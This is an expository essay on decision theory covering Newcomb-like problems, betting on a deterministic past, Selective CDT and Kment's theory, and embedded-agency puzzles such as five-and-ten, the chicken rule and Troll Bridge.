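Aryal and colleagues have written what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In their Newcomb's problem the prizes are $10 and $1, so one-boxing is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent made the better choice on each side of that threshold. However, they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and acknowledge that it has nothing to learn in this setting. They also wrote the prediction's dependence on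 the policy directly into its model, so the experiment confirms that the program calculates the better choice correctly. Here the agent does better only than CDT, since an EDT agent would one-box at the same accuracies.

Aryal and colleagues did test learning in a different task, which shows how much reward worst-case planning can lose. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in some worlds the option that usually gives the higher reward occasionally brings a loss of 1,000. When such worlds were common but a Bayesian learner had assumed they were rare, its median shortfall from the best policy was 610, against 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When they were rare and the Bayesian learner had assumed so, its median shortfall was 0.4, against 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

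### A wrong prediction that nothing exposes

The trick breaks down for Drescher's transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, who fills the large box only for someone who would take it alone on seeing it full. Two policies matter. Both take everything if the large box is empty, and they differ in what they do if it is full:

| On seeing it full | Predictor expected her to take one | Predictor expected her to take both | Worst case |
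|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The problem arises in the top right cell, where the predictor wrongly concludes that the agent would take both boxes if she saw that the large one was full, and so leaves it empty. She takes both because the large box is empty. She never sees it full, so nothing exposes the mistake and she gets no infinite reward. Both policies have a worst case of $1,000, and the agent has no reason to choose the one that would earn a million. Policies that leave the $1,000 behind when the large box is empty have a worst case of $0.

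Suppose there is a 1% chance that the large box is full regardless of the forecast. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing a full box and proving the forecast wrong. Its expected payoff in that case is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × ∞, which is infinite, so taking one box has a worst case of $1,000,000. Taking both has a worst case of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, as it would for any chance above zero. A small chance of finding the large box empty would not have helped, because both policies choose the same action when the box is empty.

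The version that replaces infinity with zero weight needs more than one round to get this result. If losses are scaled so that $1,001,000 is 0 and $0 is 1, getting only $1,000 is a loss of about 0.999. In a single round with the wrong forecast, the exposed 1% disappears and the other 99% remains. Both policies then have a worst case of 0.99 × 0.999, or 0.989, so they still tie. But a forecast that stays wrong loses another 1% of its weight in every round. By the same arithmetic, the worst average loss for someone who takes one box falls to about 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.04 over 1,000, while it stays at 0.989 for someone who takes both.

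The noise restored what Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if what happens to the agent never depends on what it would do in a situation with probability zero. In adamShimi's more formal statement, if two policies lead to the same acts throughout some environment, then that environment must be possible for both policies or for neither. The transparent boxes violate this because both policies lead the agent to take everything when the large box is empty, yet a perfect predictor leaves it empty for only one of them. (AdamShimi's example has "full" and "empty" the wrong way round.) With the noise added, the policies lead to different acts 1% of the time, so the problem no longer violates the condition. Gelb's sequence ends with a theorem relating the best policy in the model to the best policy in the original problem when pseudocausality holds.

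The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary. Gelb also considers a predictor that leaves the large box empty only if it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An agent with this policy never sees an empty box and gets $1,001,000. Her payoff depends on what she would do in a situation that never arises, but the trick still finds her policy, because if the predictor left the box empty, her choice would immediately prove it wrong. If an agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty, the predictor could fill it by mistake without the mistake being noticed, but that outcome is too good to be her worst case. The reader who advised taking even an empty box, in the discussion of *“Fake Options”*, was right about this kind of predictor.

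Kosoy mentions two ways to rescue Drescher's version and calls both a little hacky. One is to give events that never happen an infinitely small probability instead of zero, which complicates the mathematics considerably. The other is for the agent to add the noise itself, by occasionally letting a coin reverse the act it intended. The box's contents depend on the reversed act, so even an agent that intends to take both boxes will sometimes see a full box. Learning algorithms often include random exploration, but Kosoy says she sees no deep philosophical justification for using it here.

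### Whether a fair problem has to be learnable

Another response is to accept the failure. In 2021 Kosoy was unsure whether pseudocausality was a good enough standard of fairness. In her later exchange with Leong, she leaned towards thinking that agents should not be expected to succeed without it. A learner that observes something a hypothesis rules out has to discard that hypothesis and rely on the others. UDT instead requires an agent to keep following the best policy for that hypothesis even after such an observation. If someone is convinced that the large box will be empty and then sees a million dollars in it, their model of the predictor has failed, and Kosoy sees no reason for them to keep acting as though it were correct.

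Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as unfair if it rewards or punishes a decision procedure as such. Kosoy would also require a fair problem to be pseudocausal, because otherwise there is no guarantee that an agent can learn the right behaviour. She accepts that an agent might fail to act as it would earlier have wanted itself to act in problems that aren't pseudocausal.

Leong replied that learning agents should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that a theorem would show this to be impossible, but she did not have one. Her standard also has the awkward consequence that Drescher's problem is fair if the large box is full by accident once in a million rounds, but unfair if this never happens. Kosoy's agent fails only when the predictor is perfect, which is the only case where deleting outcomes works in the original Newcomb's problem. She can explain why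 such a small difference matters better than someone who deletes outcomes can, since a learner can eventually observe a rare event but can never observe one that doesn't happen. Her explanation is less help to someone who faces the boxes once and already knows the rules.

Kosoy soon qualified her answer, after her spouse pointed out that she had misdescribed infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which hypotheses are about the physical universe and the computations running in it. Pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for physicalist agents. In a straightforward repeated version of Drescher's problem, such an agent would take one box.

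The physicalist agent would still depart from UDT in more complicated cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent one-boxes, but the physicalist agent might not, because it may regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as a different agent whose choice it cannot predict.

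## A bet on whether the past determined your choice

A choice can match something outside the agent even if nobody has predicted or copied it. Determinism is the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at any one time together settle everything that happens later. If it is true, the distant past already settled every choice people make today. This rarely matters to a decision, because payoffs seldom depend on how atoms were arranged back then. A chapter on deterministic cases in Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) opens with an exception, "Betting on the Past".

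### Two bets on one proposition

Ahmed also presents the case in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie must take one of two bets on the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause her now to take Bet 2. In Bet 1 she stakes $1 to win $10, and in Bet 2 she stakes $10 to win $1.

Ahmed then makes P more exact. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie believes in determinism and believes she is free to take either bet.

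The table puts her payoffs beside those of Newcomb's problem:

| | P true | P false | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, or two-boxing | $10 | −$1 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Bet 2, or one-boxing | $1 | −$10 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Let *p* be Suzie's probability for P. Under CDT, *p* is the same for both bets because nothing she does can change the world of ten million years ago. Bet 1 is worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 at every value of *p*, just as two-boxing is always better by $1,000. But Suzie knows that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2.

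Ahmed points out that Suzie could win the $10 only if a law of nature failed. In taking Bet 1, she bets against laws that she is sure will hold. A bookmaker who knew that she followed CDT could take a dollar from her as often as she was willing to play.

Bet 2 can be better under EDT even if Suzie isn't certain of determinism. Bet 1 always loses $1, because the past cannot have determined that she would lower her hand if she raises it. If *d* is the probability that the past determined her act, given that she takes Bet 2, then the expected value of Bet 2 is 11*d* − 10 dollars, which is more than −$1 if *d* is above 9/11, or about 82%.

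### Why causal theorists want different verdicts

Ahmed reports that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor never erred, but that everyone he asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. This included causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT must agree with them. He adds that a supernatural predictor is easy to dismiss as science fiction, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

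Ahmed considers the pruning objection, which holds that Suzie can be sure she won't get the $10 or the −$10, so her real choice is between −$1 and $1. He replies that a causal decision theorist isn't entitled to delete the cells for those two outcomes. Before Suzie decides, she thinks she may well take Bet 2, so she gives P some probability, and CDT assigns that same probability to the $10 cell. As with the copies, pruning would give P a different probability in each row, which CDT does not allow.

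A causal theorist who wants to take Bet 2 and both boxes therefore needs a modified theory that deletes the mismatched cells in the left half of the table but keeps those in the right half. Adam Elga describes a similar problem in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and is confident of a deterministic theory, should surely affirm it when asked. Causal decision theorists want to endorse this answer and also recommend two-boxing, but many existing decision theories don't allow both.

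Some causal theorists reply that Suzie isn't facing a decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that an agent in such a case cannot consistently think that both acts are open. In a more careful version, the philosopher James Joyce thinks that people make real decisions even if determinism is true, but not when the circumstances in the table already specify which act they will perform.

A case with three acts makes this reply hard to accept. Each of three possible pasts rules out one act and leaves the other two open:

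| | Past rules out A | Past rules out B | Past rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Whichever past is actual, the agent can choose between two acts. If the three pasts are equally likely, CDT favours A, whose expected payoff is about $33, compared with about $7 each for B and C. But nobody can collect the $100, so A is certain to pay nothing, while B and C are each certain to pay $10. We can clearly advise the agent, and the advice depends on ignoring the cells that can't occur.

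### Deleting outcomes that would break a law

The three-act case comes from Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, who draw their line by the laws of nature. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. For each act, delete any circumstance in which the agent knows that the act would violate an actual law.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining circumstances in that row so that they add up to 1.
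3. Choose the act with the highest expected payoff under the rescaled probabilities.

This leaves Suzie with −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, no cell is known to break a law of nature. A believer in determinism thinks one of her two acts would break a law, but she doesn't know which, so she deletes no cells and takes both boxes. The procedure is pruning with an explicit rescaling step.

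Sandgren and Williamson argue for the rule using the example of Simone, who is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. She knows that the proposition, if true, determines that she will not take a certain bet. The bet wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. Under CDT, the bet is worth $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson accept that if the proposition is true, Simone would win the car if she bet. They deny that this gives her a reason to bet, because she would be acting in the hope of breaking a law.

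According to Sandgren and Williamson, Simone deletes the cell because of what she already believes about the laws, not because of what her act would indicate. Their proposal therefore differs from EDT, even though her betting would be conclusive evidence that the proposition is false. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the agent is certain that the prediction is right but no law guarantees it, she deletes nothing and two-boxes, whereas under EDT she would one-box.

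The rule is less clear when the agent is only 99% sure that an outcome would break a law. Sandgren and Williamson describe three options without choosing between them. If deletion requires certainty, Suzie goes back to Bet 1 if she has the slightest doubt. If it requires only high confidence, the rule needs a cutoff, which they suggest may be vague. If it requires knowledge, the answer depends on both how confident she is and how she came to her belief.

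Ahmed also gives a version in which certainty about the laws doesn't help. The laws are probabilistic, and make it 80% likely that Suzie's act agrees with some past condition Q, in the way it agreed with P in the earlier version. The first bet now pays $3 if Q was true and loses $1 if not, while the second pays $1 if Q was true and loses $3 if not. When each outcome is weighted by its probability given the bet she takes, the first bet loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents. CDT still favours the first by $2. The laws allow every outcome, so there are no impossible ones to delete. Sandgren and Williamson leave cases with thoroughly indeterministic laws for future work.

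### What would have been the same

A rule for deleting impossible outcomes does not specify what would have been different if Suzie had acted otherwise. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes the difficulty for versions of CDT that rely on such conditionals. On the standard theory of these conditionals, if the laws are deterministic, any difference in the present would require either a violation of the laws or a different distant past.

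David Lewis accepted a violation of the laws. To evaluate "if she had raised her hand", he considered worlds exactly like ours until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" makes her raise it. This causes trouble in a companion problem of Ahmed's, in which a scientist must affirm or deny a deterministic theory L and wants only to say something true. Suppose L is true and she affirms it. In the nearest worlds where she denies it, a miracle has occurred, so L is false there and her denial is correct. Denying L therefore seems to do at least as well as affirming it, and CDT permits her to deny a theory she is almost certain is true.

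Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer two repairs. The first allows impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are the same as ours but the scientist acts differently. The second interprets her statement as a claim about the laws of the actual world, so its truth doesn't depend on what she would have said in other worlds. Under either repair, she should affirm L.

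Neither repair helps Suzie, because P already concerns the actual laws. Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead because P is kept fixed. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their repairs with the deletion rule. To show why both are necessary, they suppose a physicist tells the scientist that L determines that she will not affirm L. The repairs alone still imply that she should affirm L, even though her affirmation could be true only if she broke a law, but adding the deletion rule implies that she should deny it.

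On Cian Dorr's account of conditionals, the laws stay fixed and the past varies, so if Suzie had taken Bet 1, the distant past would have been slightly different and P would have been false. As Schwarz explains in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a version of CDT that uses Dorr's conditionals gives the verdicts Ahmed prefers, though Ahmed objects to relying on a dependence that isn't causal. Kment replies by replacing P with a proposition about the universe's actual past, combined with whatever the laws would have been. On Dorr's account, neither of these depends on which bet Suzie takes, so Bet 1 dominates again, although she is as certain as before that it will lose.

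Gallow has tried to avoid both horns of the dilemma. According to Schwarz's blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Gallow's 2023 theory aims to preserve two claims about a deterministic world: if you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz is not convinced that both can be preserved.

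Schwarz explained the obstacle in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). Suzie controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But together they logically determine what she does, so she can't hold both fixed while varying her act. Anyone who tries must either describe an inconsistent outcome or accept two claims separately but refuse to combine them. Schwarz explored such proposals himself, and Williamson and Sandgren quote his doubts about them. He asked how an agent could value a contradictory outcome, or calculate an option's value if its consequences could not be combined.

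Even a theory that overcame this obstacle would not automatically recommend Bet 2. If the initial conditions and the laws would have been the same whichever bet Suzie took, P's truth value would have been the same too, and Bet 1 would still be better by $9 in each column. To prefer Bet 2, she would need a further reason to ignore the $10.

### Kment's assumption that the act is possible

On Kment's view, as in the case of the unerring predictor, the agent holds fixed whatever her decision doesn't causally affect, which here means the past and the laws. An act that these facts rule out has no defined value, so Kment has her evaluate each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. They allow Bet 1 only if P is false and Bet 2 only if P is true, so Suzie compares losing $1 with winning $1 and takes Bet 2.

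In Newcomb's problem, his theory's recommendation depends on how confident the agent is that earlier facts determine the choice. An agent who is certain of this should use EDT's figures, on which one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the predictor is 99% accurate. An agent who is certain that it is false should use CDT's figures, on which two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. An agent who is unsure should take a weighted average of the two sets of figures.

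Even a small probability of determinism is enough to give one-boxing the higher average payoff. Suppose the agent gives determinism probability *d*, thinks she is equally likely to choose either act, and expects the predictor to be 99% accurate whether or not determinism is true. The assumption that an act is possible removes half of the deterministic cases, so the deterministic part of the average has weight *w* = (*d*/2)/(1 − *d*/2). One-boxing gains $979,000 in that part and gives up $1,000 in the rest. It is therefore better if *w* is above 1/980, which happens when *d* is above about 0.2%. So on Kment's theory, a causal decision theorist may take both boxes only if she is almost certain that nothing in the past determines her choice.

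What his theory recommends also changes abruptly. Suppose the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and knows that earlier facts make one of her acts 99.99% likely without determining it. She two-boxes, and would do so however close to 100% the figure was. Once she is certain that earlier facts determine her act, she one-boxes. Kment replies that this jump is unsurprising because the probabilities that matter also jump. The probability that the box is full, given that one-boxing is possible, goes from 50% to 99% when she becomes certain. This explains the jump, but a critic who doubts that possibility should matter so much more than probability will have the same doubt about relying on these conditional probabilities.

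His rule is not simply EDT for believers in determinism, as another bet on a theory L shows. The agent wants to speak truly, and there are three possibilities:

| Probability | Is L true? | Will she affirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | No, the past and L determine that she denies it |
| 10% | Yes | Yes, the past and L determine that she affirms it |
| 30% | No | With a chance of 1 in 7 |

L is 70% likely to be true, and her act gives no evidence about it, so under EDT she affirms it. Under Kment's rule, assuming that she can affirm L rules out the first possibility. The other two have weights of 10 and 30, so her affirmation has a 25% chance of being true. Assuming that she can deny L rules out the second possibility instead, so her denial has a 30/90, or 33%, chance of being true. She therefore denies a theory she thinks is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but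 others may take it as a reason to doubt the rule.

Kment also has a counterexample to Selective CDT. A coin tossed yesterday had a 40% chance of landing heads. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she has a 40% chance of winning. If she lowers it, P is true, so she has a 60% chance. But the laws allow her to win or lose whichever she does, so on Kment's reading of Selective CDT she deletes nothing, and raising her hand seems better by 40 cents. A table with separate columns for P and for the coin would give the right answer, but Sandgren and Williamson use columns that distinguish only how outcomes depend on acts.

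### A predictor who calculates the choice

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines the state of the world at dawn and uses the laws to calculate what the agent will do. If the laws guarantee that the calculation is right, then two-boxing with a full box would break a law, just as winning $10 with Bet 1 would. Selective CDT deletes both outcomes, which leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, Selective CDT keeps all four outcomes. The headings describe what the agent is certain of:

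| | Bet on the past | Choice not determined, 99% accurate predictor | Choice determined, 99% accurate predictor | Laws guarantee a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Bet 1 | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Selective CDT | Bet 2 | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Kment's theory | Bet 2 | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| EDT | Bet 2 | One box | One box | One box |

In the last column, neither rule gives a causal theorist both of the verdicts she wants. Elga argues that this is unavoidable because no way of supposing an act can both give the right answer in a bet on the laws and recommend two-boxing when the contents of the box depend on those same laws.

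Neither rule depends on whether the predictor computes anything. If the smoking lesion produces smoking by a deterministic law, and nobody smokes without it, then smoking without the lesion would break a law, just as a wrong prediction would. An agent who uses Selective CDT deletes that outcome and refrains from smoking. Someone who follows Kment's theory also refrains if she is certain that the past determines her choice, because she then uses EDT's figures. For the same reason, she pays when she receives the termite letter.

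FDT seems to group the cases differently. P concerns both how atoms were arranged ten million years ago and what follows from that arrangement under the laws. Anyone who worked this out in full would have to work through Suzie's deliberation, as a predictor does. An FDT agent could therefore keep the ancient state and the laws the same, suppose that her decision function had a different output, and treat P as having a different truth value. She would take Bet 2, and she would take only one box in Newcomb's problem. The lesion's presence does not follow from her deliberation in this way, so she would still smoke. But to treat P this way, she has to suppose that the same state and laws lead to a different result, which is a counterpossible.

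Williamson and Sandgren give an example where logic alone rules out a cell. A bet costs $10 if the agent takes this very bet and pays $100 if she doesn't, and turning it down costs nothing. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will bet, and holds that probability fixed, betting seems to be worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89. But nobody can win the $100, because that would require both taking the bet and not taking it. Similarly, the meaning of P implies that Suzie cannot actually win her $10, though only determinism rules out her −$10.

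### Ahmed's case for EDT

EDT recommends Bet 2 without any rule about deletion, and its advice changes gradually if the laws or the predictor become less reliable. Ahmed thinks deliberating agents should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. This would replace the usual picture of a decision, in which different futures branch from a shared past.

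Ahmed explains CDT's mistake with a bet on tennis. An oracle says that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. Someone betting on a clay match should ignore the 95%. Ahmed argues that, similarly, Bet 1 does better across a range of nearby worlds, but Suzie should care about how it does in the actual world, where it is certain to lose.

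This is a strong argument against CDT as its defenders usually state it. A causal theorist can still insist on Bet 1 and treat the lost dollar as she treats the missing million in Newcomb's problem, but Ahmed found nobody who wanted to. The argument for EDT is weaker, because an agent can take Bet 2 for reasons other than EDT's. The tennis analogy would also support paying after receiving the termite letter, since everyone who pays in the actual world has a house without termites. Someone who thinks the homeowner should refuse needs to explain why Suzie's act bears on P when the homeowner's payment does not bear on the termites.

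## An agent that can prove what it will do

Suzie believes that the past has settled which bet she will take, but she doesn't know which. A computer program that can read its own source code might work out its choice before making it. An objection to pruning in the exchange under Soares's essay is based on this possibility. If a deterministic program runs in a deterministic world, only one outcome is logically possible, so a program that deleted every impossible outcome would have nothing to compare the remaining one with.

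The commenter who favoured pruning replied that several outcomes remain after pruning. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can still take one box or two. The commenter's chess program is deterministic too, yet it has several legal moves to rank. A program that solves Rubik's cubes works in the same way, without an opponent whose moves might seem to add uncertainty.

The objector saw no difference in principle between an outcome where a program returns something it doesn't return and an outcome where 1 = 2. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, the objector added that one could call an outcome possible from the agent's point of view, but the set of possible outcomes would then depend on how the agent prunes and for how long. An agent might even hurt itself by "overzealous" pruning.

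The chess program shows that determinism alone doesn't prevent choice. Drescher, in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), likewise argued that choices occur in a deterministic universe, with no exception for free will. But a chess program never examines its own code, so it never discovers that it will reject all but one of the legal moves. An agent in Newcomb's problem has to reason about a predictor who is reasoning about the agent, and if it does so thoroughly enough, it may learn what it will choose.

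### Taking five dollars instead of ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its simplest example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent has access to its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

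The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though the five is never worth more than the ten.

The problem comes from the meaning of "if" in a formal proof, where "if A, then B" excludes only the case where A is true and B is false. Such a statement is therefore a deletion in the sense used in this dispute. For example, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" deletes the outcomes where the agent takes the ten and gets $5 or $10. If the agent actually takes the five, the row for the ten contains no real outcomes, so every statement that begins "if I take the ten" is true.

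Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, turns this quirk into a wrong choice. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs and proofs. According to the theorem, if PA can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", PA can prove *S* itself. Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". The argument then runs:

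1. Suppose *S* has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof, and because 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of *S* is true because its "if" clause is false.
5. Therefore, if *S* has a proof, *S* is true.
6. PA can carry out all of this reasoning from the two source codes, so by Löb's theorem PA proves *S*.

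The agent finds this proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, although nothing in it is false. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that the ten would bring nothing, but that proof works because the agent rejects the ten. Further thought won't correct the mistake, since acting on *S* makes *S* true. The LessWrong post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the same problem for an agent that becomes certain of what it will do and then does it because it is certain.

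The agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten only by default, so the example may seem rigged. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that accepts any proof of what both acts yield and chooses the better act. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because this universe is so simple that the genuine proof is very short. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly gets longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. In a complicated universe, the agent would find the spurious proof first.

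People have no such trouble with banknotes. Someone who knows she will take the ten may believe something absurd about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the five. This does no harm, because the belief is about the worse option. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option, so the agent never takes that option and never finds out that the belief is false.

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't obviously help. If an agent is certain that it will take the five, EDT cannot evaluate taking the ten, because that act has probability zero. The chance of hardware failure might keep an agent from ever being certain, but an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious reasoning within that 95%. What happens after a hardware failure is also a poor guide to what an act would normally lead to. Demski and Garrabrant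 imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to end badly, because it would be insane at the time. If it always turns left because of that expectation, its reasoning is faulty.

### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version of UDT that avoids the error in five-and-ten. The algorithm considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it goes through the available acts and looks for a proof in PA that the outcome would follow if its own program returned that act. It returns the first act for which it finds such a proof.

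Suppose the algorithm plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The algorithm first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3, then for a proof that defecting yields 3, and finds neither. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell the algorithm where its copies are, because it derives the outcome from both players' code.

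Pruning and recognising logical connections come closest to being one procedure in this setting. The proof that cooperating yields 2 uses the connection between the two copies' programs to rule out the outcome where one cooperates and the other defects. For the same reason, the algorithm can't distinguish a conditional that reflects a connection from one that is true only because the act never happens.

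The weakness appears when the algorithm evaluates another program's options. Suppose a program has the options High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. PA can prove that the program never returns Med, so it can also prove "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the algorithm considers Med before High, it names Med as the best option.

The same mistake protects the algorithm when it evaluates itself. Suppose PA could prove that the algorithm will not return some act. PA could then also prove that this act leads to the best outcome on the list. The algorithm would therefore return it, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So if PA is consistent (never proves both a statement and its negation), the algorithm either gets the best outcome or never proves that it will not return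 a given act. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the ten.

The algorithm is more a definition than a usable program, because no computer can settle in general whether a proof exists. It also gives little guidance in a world with chance events, where an act may have no provable outcome. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which the algorithm finds all the proofs it needs and still does badly. A human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees the 9, proves that 1 is its best reply, and gets $1. It would have done better if the human had thought it a weaker predictor.

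### Never ruling out one's own acts

A more direct safeguard, which researchers call the chicken rule, has the agent look for proofs that it will not take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. According to a reply in the discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, this can work because proving that one will take the five is not the same as taking it, since the algorithm may tell the agent to take the ten as soon as it finds such a proof.

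Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not take the ten. The agent would find the proof and take the ten, and PA could verify this and contradict itself. If PA is consistent, then, no such proof exists and the agent never has to carry out its threat. The rule also interrupts the argument for taking the five. At step 2, PA can no longer conclude that an agent with a proof of *S* takes the five, because PA cannot exclude that the chicken rule will make the agent take the ten. (Excluding it would mean proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.)

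In terms of decision tables, the chicken rule forbids an agent to prune its own acts. The agent may delete a combination of an act and a circumstance, but never a whole row. Drescher's pedestrian broke this rule when she concluded from her record that she could not walk into traffic. She and the program in five-and-ten both make the mistake of drawing conclusions from an empty row. She concludes that a terrible act would be safe because no car would hit her, while the program concludes that the better act would turn out badly.

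If the pedestrian followed the rule literally, she would step into the road as soon as she proved that she would stay on the pavement. This is harmless as long as no such proof exists. But her evidence was a record of 100 occasions, not a proof, so she would need a version of the rule for probabilities. In one version, the agent takes any act whose probability falls below some small threshold. In another, it occasionally tries each act at random, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats as the counterpart of the chicken rule. A pedestrian who tried acts at random would eventually step in front of a car.

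Exploration can also teach an agent the wrong lesson about acts that somebody predicts. Demski and Garrabrant describe a candidate for a security guard job in a world where everyone occasionally acts at random. The interviewer can read the candidate's source code and wants someone too honest to steal. A random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer either fails to foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. The candidate learns from such thefts that stealing is profitable, but a candidate who stole habitually would not have been hired. Random acts have no connection with the interviewer's prediction, so they don't teach the agent how its choices are connected to predictions, which is what it most needs to learn in Newcomb-like problems.

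### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats the chicken rule. *Troll Bridge* explains his result with a story in which an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0.

In the purely logical version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove, much as Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm does. Hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent nevertheless reasons as follows:

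1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also found a proof that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. PA can verify that the agent crosses, so PA proves two different payoffs for the same act and is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
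6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent takes the stream. That choice is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Oddly, though, the agent is certain that the bridge would have exploded, when it ought to be unsure. It also seems to reason as though its crossing could determine whether arithmetic is consistent.

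One reader thought the reasoning was sane. An agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, the reader argued, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The post's author replied that a chess player working out what would follow from a move has to ignore the thought "I would be insane to play this, so I would play the rest of the game badly too". Otherwise the reasoning could be circular, with the move looking insane only because the player avoids it for looking insane.

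The mistake is harder to excuse in the version with probabilities. The agent gives probability zero to anything it can refute. If it gives crossing probability zero, the chicken rule makes it cross, and if it gives not crossing probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected payoff and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

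Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses anyway. It can't have crossed for a higher expected payoff, because −10 is less than the 0 it would get by not crossing. So it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. This means that if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it doesn't cross.

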